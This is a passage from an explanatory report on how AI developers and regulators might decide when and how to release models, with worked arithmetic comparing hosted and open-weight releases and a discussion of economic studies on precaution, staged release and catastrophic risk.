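A higher tax would reduce the losses but also discourage a firm that has good reason to be confident. A tax that rose steeply enough after the fourth step would work, but it would in effect be a limit.

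Small differences in attitude to risk can cause large losses. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, society has a relative risk aversion of 2. Under weak optimism, society's worst possible result is bounded if the firm's relative risk aversion is 1.6 but unbounded if it is 1.4.

They think weak optimism is most likely where harm would come as a rare disaster, such as a laboratory-caused pandemic or an AI catastrophe. They respond to Sam Altman's case for learning through release by arguing that, without strict regulation, a little learning can be worse than none.

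A drawback of a hard limit is that it also stops a firm whose private evidence is excellent. If the technology is beneficial, society loses 10 for every step that the limit prevents. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they argue that the loss is small when the regulator learns quickly and that the alternatives can turn out far worse when it learns slowly. Their argument is persuasive if the possible harm is enormous compared with the gains, but much less so for ordinary products.

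Koh and Sanguanmoo's results also don't determine where the limit should be, which depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. In their model people learn by taking steps, so a firm waiting at its limit produces no new evidence. That matters less for drugs, where each new patient provides the same kind of evidence and the regulator can require firms to report it. They describe AI as "opaque", because nobody knows how much the next generation of models will reveal about later ones, and suggest that regulators may have to pay for research themselves. A limit also binds only the firms the regulator governs, so it does little about a rival abroad.

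### Stop, go, or wait and monitor

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, proposes a rule with three outcomes. The regulator multiplies the cost of blocking a safe product by the chance that the product is safe, then divides the result by the cost of allowing a harmful product times the chance that it is harmful. If the ratio is very low, the regulator should stop the product without waiting for more evidence. If it is very high, the regulator should let the product go ahead. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor.

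In the running example, an immediate release is worth 110 if the system is safe and −190 if it isn't. The probability that it is safe is 0.8, so wrongly blocking it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 110 = 88 and wrongly allowing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 190 = 38, a ratio of about 2.3.

Whether 2.3 counts as very high depends on how well tests can separate safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose dangerous systems score higher on a test, on average, than safe ones. If the two averages are one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) apart, the best cutoff stops 37 per cent of dangerous systems and 9 per cent of safe ones. Test results can then change the regulator's decision, so it should keep monitoring. If the averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best cutoff lets almost every system through.

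With that weak test, the rule is very sensitive to the size of the harm. If an unsafe system would do damage of 1,000 instead of 200, the ratio falls to 0.44 and the regulator should stop almost everything. Kaivanto offers this as one explanation for polarised debates about AI. People who don't trust the science have no reason to wait for it, so they choose "stop" or "go" immediately, depending on which mistake worries them more.

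Kaivanto also adds quasi-option value to the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful product. In the running example, it is simpler to adjust the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. If the company can learn the truth and release the system later, holding back a safe system loses only the immediate benefit of 10, not 110. The ratio falls from 2.3 to 0.2, so the rule, which favoured release, now favours waiting.

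In Kaivanto's account, sandboxes work because limits on time and scale keep the ratio out of the "stop" range while the regulator learns. This requires the limits to reduce the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit, as they do in the example with steps, where the early steps are the least dangerous. If a trial with 1 per cent of users brings 1 per cent of the benefit and 1 per cent of the harm, the ratio is the same as for a full release, and only the information gained justifies the trial.

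Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular uses of AI, but not general-purpose models. For example, the UK's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices, and it can list what might go wrong with them. Nobody can list everything that careless users, honest users and criminals might do with a general-purpose model, so nobody can estimate the costs needed to apply the rule. Such models also spread easily across borders.

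This is a strong objection to calculating a precise ratio, but a weaker one to limits in general. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator still needs an overall estimate of the harm, which is difficult to make. But it could cap the number of users, or the computing power used in training, without knowing every use in advance.

### Pilots and big releases

Firms also have their own reasons to proceed in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, whose author works at a venture capital firm, compares installing AI fully, running a pilot and waiting. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills the business gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make pilots more attractive and can make full installation less attractive, because a system installed today may benefit from only part of the later improvements. In this model, a business that abandons a pilot loses only the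 money it spent on the pilot, so the result doesn't carry over to trials that could harm other people.

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models AI companies that can choose between cheap updates, which they can easily reverse, and costly new designs, which they can't. He predicts long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional big releases. He also predicts that companies will publish less about performance and safety just before a big release. He has not yet tested these theoretical predictions against data. If he is right, a regulator who relied on what companies publish would have the least new information just before the steps that are hardest to reverse, so an adjustable limit would need compulsory reporting.

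### A preview before open weights

If the company in the running example offers a hosted preview before publishing the weights, and the preview has an even chance of revealing the danger in time, the preview is worth 70, compared with 50 for publishing at once. The preview adds nothing if the company would publish the weights regardless of what it found.

Mistral, a French AI company, followed this order with Mistral Large 4. On 6 October 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was opening a hosted preview and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had published them by 29 October. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's AI chips, so many organisations could keep and use a copy.

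The preview led to changes in the model. Early testers wanted more control over how long it reasons, so Mistral added settings for this. Mistral also worked with cybersecurity companies to test how well the model finds and repairs software flaws. By Mistral's own measurements, the share of malicious cyber requests that the model refuses rose from 95 to 97 per cent.

But the preview was a weak test of whether to publish. Mistral had set the publication date before the preview began. It could have cancelled, but its account describes only improvements to the product and no result that would have stopped publication. It also trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its score on one programming test from 28 to 41 per cent. The published model was therefore more capable than the one people had tried, and could have had faults that the preview could not have revealed.

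The refusal rate describes the model as Mistral trained it. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, which users of a hosted preview normally can't do. Mistral could have learned more about the risks of releasing the weights, which is irreversible, by first letting testers retrain the final version on its own servers. It could also have decided beforehand which results would make it keep the weights private.

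## A release decision worked through with all the parts

A developer in Mistral's position has to judge how much it would learn by waiting, how much it would learn from use, whether it could still act on that knowledge, and what would be lost by delaying. Earlier sections varied these factors one at a time in the running example. The condition below combines them by extending the example's arithmetic. It doesn't come from the economic literature, and its inputs are still invented.

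### The combined condition

As before, B is the benefit of an early release, G is the later gain if the system is safe, H is the harm if it isn't, and p is the chance that it is safe. If the system is unsafe, w is the chance that a delay reveals this, and d is the chance that use reveals it. The chance that the company can't withdraw a released system is r, and f is the share of the later gain lost by delaying.

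A company that releases an unsafe system now avoids the harm only if use reveals the danger and a withdrawal is possible. The chance of both is d(1 − r), so releasing now is worth

B + pG − (1 − p)H × [1 − d(1 − r)]

A company that waits shelves the system if it finds a danger and otherwise releases it. It gives up B and part of G, and suffers the harm only if the delay missed the danger. Waiting is worth

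(1 − f)pG − (1 − p)H × (1 − w)

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

(1 − p)H × [w − d(1 − r)] > B + f·pG

The left side is the expected harm that a delay prevents, minus the harm the company could have prevented anyway by withdrawing the system. The right side is what the delay loses.

The derivation assumes that there are two periods, that the company is risk-neutral and can't withdraw a system it releases after a delay, and that a release is worthwhile if the delay reveals no danger. B is the immediate benefit minus any harm in the first period, including harm done before a withdrawal. The condition leaves out false alarms, repairs, and the chance that a rival acts first.

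### Three releases

Suppose B is 10, p is 0.8, G is 100 and H is 200. Tests during a delay would catch half of all dangers (w = 0.5), and using the system would reveal four-fifths of them (d = 0.8).

If the company offers a hosted model, there might be a one in ten chance that it couldn't withdraw the model in time (r = 0.1). With f at zero, the left side is 40 × (0.5 − 0.72) = −8.8 and the right side is 10, so the company should release the model now. Releasing now is worth 78.8, compared with 60 from waiting.

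If it publishes the weights instead, r is 1. The left side is 40 × 0.5 = 20, which is more than 10, so the company should wait. Users would reveal as many dangers as before, but the company could do nothing about them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Because weights can't be withdrawn once published, they want developers to require further safeguards at lower levels of dangerous capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

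The combined condition makes the gap between the two cases look larger than it is, because a company could also withdraw a hosted model that it released after a delay. If tests and use find dangers independently, and f is zero, waiting is then better when

(1 − p)H × w × [1 − d(1 − r)] > B

For the hosted model the left side is 5.6. The company should still release it now, but the advantage falls from 18.8 to 4.4. This version also removes an odd result of the original condition. In that condition a later release has no off switch, so early release looks better as the harm grows whenever d(1 − r) is greater than w.

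In the corrected version, the company should delay releasing a hosted model if the expected harm, (1 − p)H, is above about 71, and an open-weight model if it is above 20. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

If delaying the open weights would lose a fifth of the later gain (f = 0.2), the left side is still 20, but the right side rises to 10 + 16 = 26. The company should then publish now, as it should for any loss above 12.5 per cent of the later gain.

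But if the company loses that fifth only because its customers move to a rival's similar model, f might be close to zero for society as a whole, and waiting would be better. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that publishing weights can be too attractive to a laboratory when doing so wins users and the harm from misuse falls on other people. A laboratory that earns money from controlled access may instead keep a model closed for longer than is good for society.

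### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table shows how much better waiting is than releasing now when one input changes. A negative number means the company should release now. The second column of results uses the corrected version for a hosted model.

| Change | Hosted model | Hosted model, withdrawal also possible after a delay | Open weights | Open weights, delay loses a fifth of the later gain |
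|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −18.8 | −4.4 | 10 | −6 |
| Immediate benefit of 5 | −13.8 | 0.6 | 15 | −1 |
| Immediate benefit of 20 | −28.8 | −14.4 | 0 | −16 |
| 70 per cent chance that the system is safe | −23.2 | −1.6 | 20 | 6 |
| 90 per cent chance that the system is safe | −14.4 | −7.2 | 0 | −18 |
| Harm of 100 | −14.4 | −7.2 | 0 | −16 |
| Harm of 400 | −27.6 | 1.2 | 30 | 14 |
| Tests catch a quarter of dangers | −28.8 | −7.2 | 0 | −16 |
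| Tests catch three-quarters of dangers | −8.8 | −1.6 | 20 | 4 |
| Use reveals 40 per cent of dangers | −4.4 | 2.8 | 10 | −6 |

If a delay loses none of the later gain, waiting is at least as good as publishing in every row for open weights. But waiting loses its advantage if the immediate benefit doubles, or if any one of the harm, the chance of danger or the quality of the tests halves. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than a factor of two.

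The calculation should also count only the harm that publication adds. If criminals could do half of the damage with someone else's model, H is 100 and there is no case for delay. Commey assumes that well-equipped attackers who can't get a model take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at that point would help the defenders more as a group. It would also help casual criminals, who rarely have a substitute.

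Commey's own model compares four policies, and its results are just as sensitive. A laboratory can keep a model under its control, let selected defenders use it before publishing the weights, publish them with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of cases, defenders first in 31 per cent, control in 18 per cent and few restrictions in 7 per cent. Control was best in only 8 per cent of cases when Commey narrowed the input ranges, and in 32 per cent when he widened them. These percentages show how often each policy was best among the inputs Commey chose, and aren't probabilities.

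### A much larger harm

Suppose the harm from an unsafe system is 2,000 instead of 200. The company is considering an open-weights release, and a delay would lose none of the later gain. The left side of the condition is now 400 × 0.5 = 200, far above 10, which seems a strong reason to wait.

But at this level of harm, a release is no longer worthwhile even when the tests find nothing. The company needs to be more than 95 per cent confident that the system is safe, and a clean result raises its confidence only from 80 to 89 per cent. A policy of releasing after a clean result would lose 120 on average, counting the cases where the tests find a danger as zero. So the company should shelve the system whatever the tests find.

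Quasi-option value is therefore zero. Publishing now is worth −310 and never publishing is worth 0, so the expected harm is the only reason not to publish. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a staged decision is a real option only if a meaningful choice remains at the end. A company that announced a delay for these tests would in effect be refusing to publish. Saying so would be more honest, because people might otherwise expect it to publish if the tests found no problems.

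If the tests caught 90 per cent of dangers, a clean result would raise the company's confidence that the system is safe to almost 98 per cent. Waiting would then be worth 80 − 40 = 40. Learning would also be worth 40, because a company that learned nothing would shelve the system and gain nothing. Quasi-option value is zero until the tests catch 80 per cent of dangers, then rises by 4 for each further percentage point. Improving the tests from 10 to 70 per cent would be worth nothing by itself, although it might be a necessary step towards 90.

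Even at this level of harm, a hosted release can be worthwhile. Offering the model now would be worth −22, but testing it first, offering it only if the tests were clean and keeping the ability to withdraw it would be worth 80 − 400 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 24. With mediocre tests and a very dangerous system, the best plan is to test first, then host the model and keep the weights private.

### Probabilities nobody can defend

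All these results depend on probabilities that somebody has to supply. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled a laboratory whose new AI system helps both attackers and defenders of software. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it. The paper found that giving the system to defenders first was better than publishing it at once or withholding it from both.

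They asked a panel of language models to estimate each side's chance of success at each stage. The finding held across the range of the panel's estimates, which is reassuring only if the true values are within that range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice governments face between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". The combined condition can't resolve this dilemma, because a company would need the missing evidence to estimate p, w and d.

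*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to situations where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. Planners dealing with climate and disaster risks use another approach, *robust decision making*, in which they check how each option performs in many plausible futures instead of looking for the best option under one set of probabilities. The paper cautions that this approach is largely untested for advanced AI.

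The table above can serve as a crude version of it. If delay loses nothing, waiting to publish open weights is never worse than publishing them now. If delay loses a fifth of the later gain, waiting can be worse by up to 18 and publishing by up to 14, so neither choice is robust. The answer still depends on which futures the planner includes, as Commey found with his ranges.

A break-even analysis requires less agreement about probabilities. For open weights with no loss from delay, people only have to judge whether the tests would prevent an expected harm of more than 10. Someone who expects a rare catastrophe and someone who expects frequent minor crimes might both conclude that they would.

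### Dangers nobody has thought of

Estimating a probability is even harder when nobody has imagined the event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. They warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen.

Suppose that the 20 per cent chance of danger in the running example covers only the dangers on the company's list, and that unimagined dangers, which the tests can't find, add another 10 points. Publishing the weights now is then worth 20 instead of 50, and waiting is worth 30 instead of 60. Waiting is still better by 10, because the unimagined dangers would do the same harm whether the company publishes now or later. But if they add more than 20 points, publishing loses money even after a clean result, so the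 company shouldn't publish at all, and it can't know whether they do.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters should then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already does something like this for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

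In the running example, such work would move some dangers onto the company's list, so the company could test for them. That could make a delay more useful, but only for the dangers somebody imagines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the problem. They also think it could calm some fears, since a vague danger may look less likely once somebody has to write down every step leading to it.

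### Losses without an agreed measure

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a mid-2025 LessWrong post, weighs the harms and benefits of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million a life, that is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the author doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights would be as large.

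The author nevertheless concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open weights help outside researchers work on safety and make the public more aware of AI, which might reduce a much larger danger. The author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, open weights would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000.

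Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. The author accepts that open weights could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models available at the time. The author called the whole judgement uncertain and decided not to campaign for or against such releases.

Economists can put a price on extinction by adding up the value of the lives it would end. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. In most of the cases he considered, this justified spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing the risk from AI, even when he placed no value on future generations. His business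 school, Stanford GSB (2026), reported that the figure was above 20 per cent in some cases. Jones said he couldn't name the right number, but that it was far more than anyone was spending.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

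The release decision depends on which of these measures is used. At $10 million a life, the deaths of about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Publishing a model that would bring a gain of $1 trillion would be worthwhile if the remaining chance of extinction was below about 1 in 3,400. If counting future generations made the loss a thousand times larger, the limit would be about 1 in 3.4 million. It is hard to see how tests could show that a new kind of system was that safe.

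### Decisions that come round again

The company in the running example releases one system, but real developers release a new one every few months, and each open-weight release can add to the danger.

That can be acceptable if each release brings enough benefit. It goes wrong when developers measure harm and benefit against different baselines. Suppose each new model adds 4 to the expected harm and 3 to the benefits. A developer counts only the harm added since its previous model, which is 4. But it credits the new model with everything it can do, which is 15 for the fifth model. It would approve every model after the first. If it releases ten models, the total expected harm is 40 and the total benefit is 30.

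Comparing both with the previous model would avoid this mistake, but not every problem with small steps. Ten models together might do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, for example by wearing out the people who repair software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each new model adds. It also notes that better defences can keep the added risk low as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open-weight release only against the last one, since a developer can't withdraw the earlier models once the total risk has become too high.
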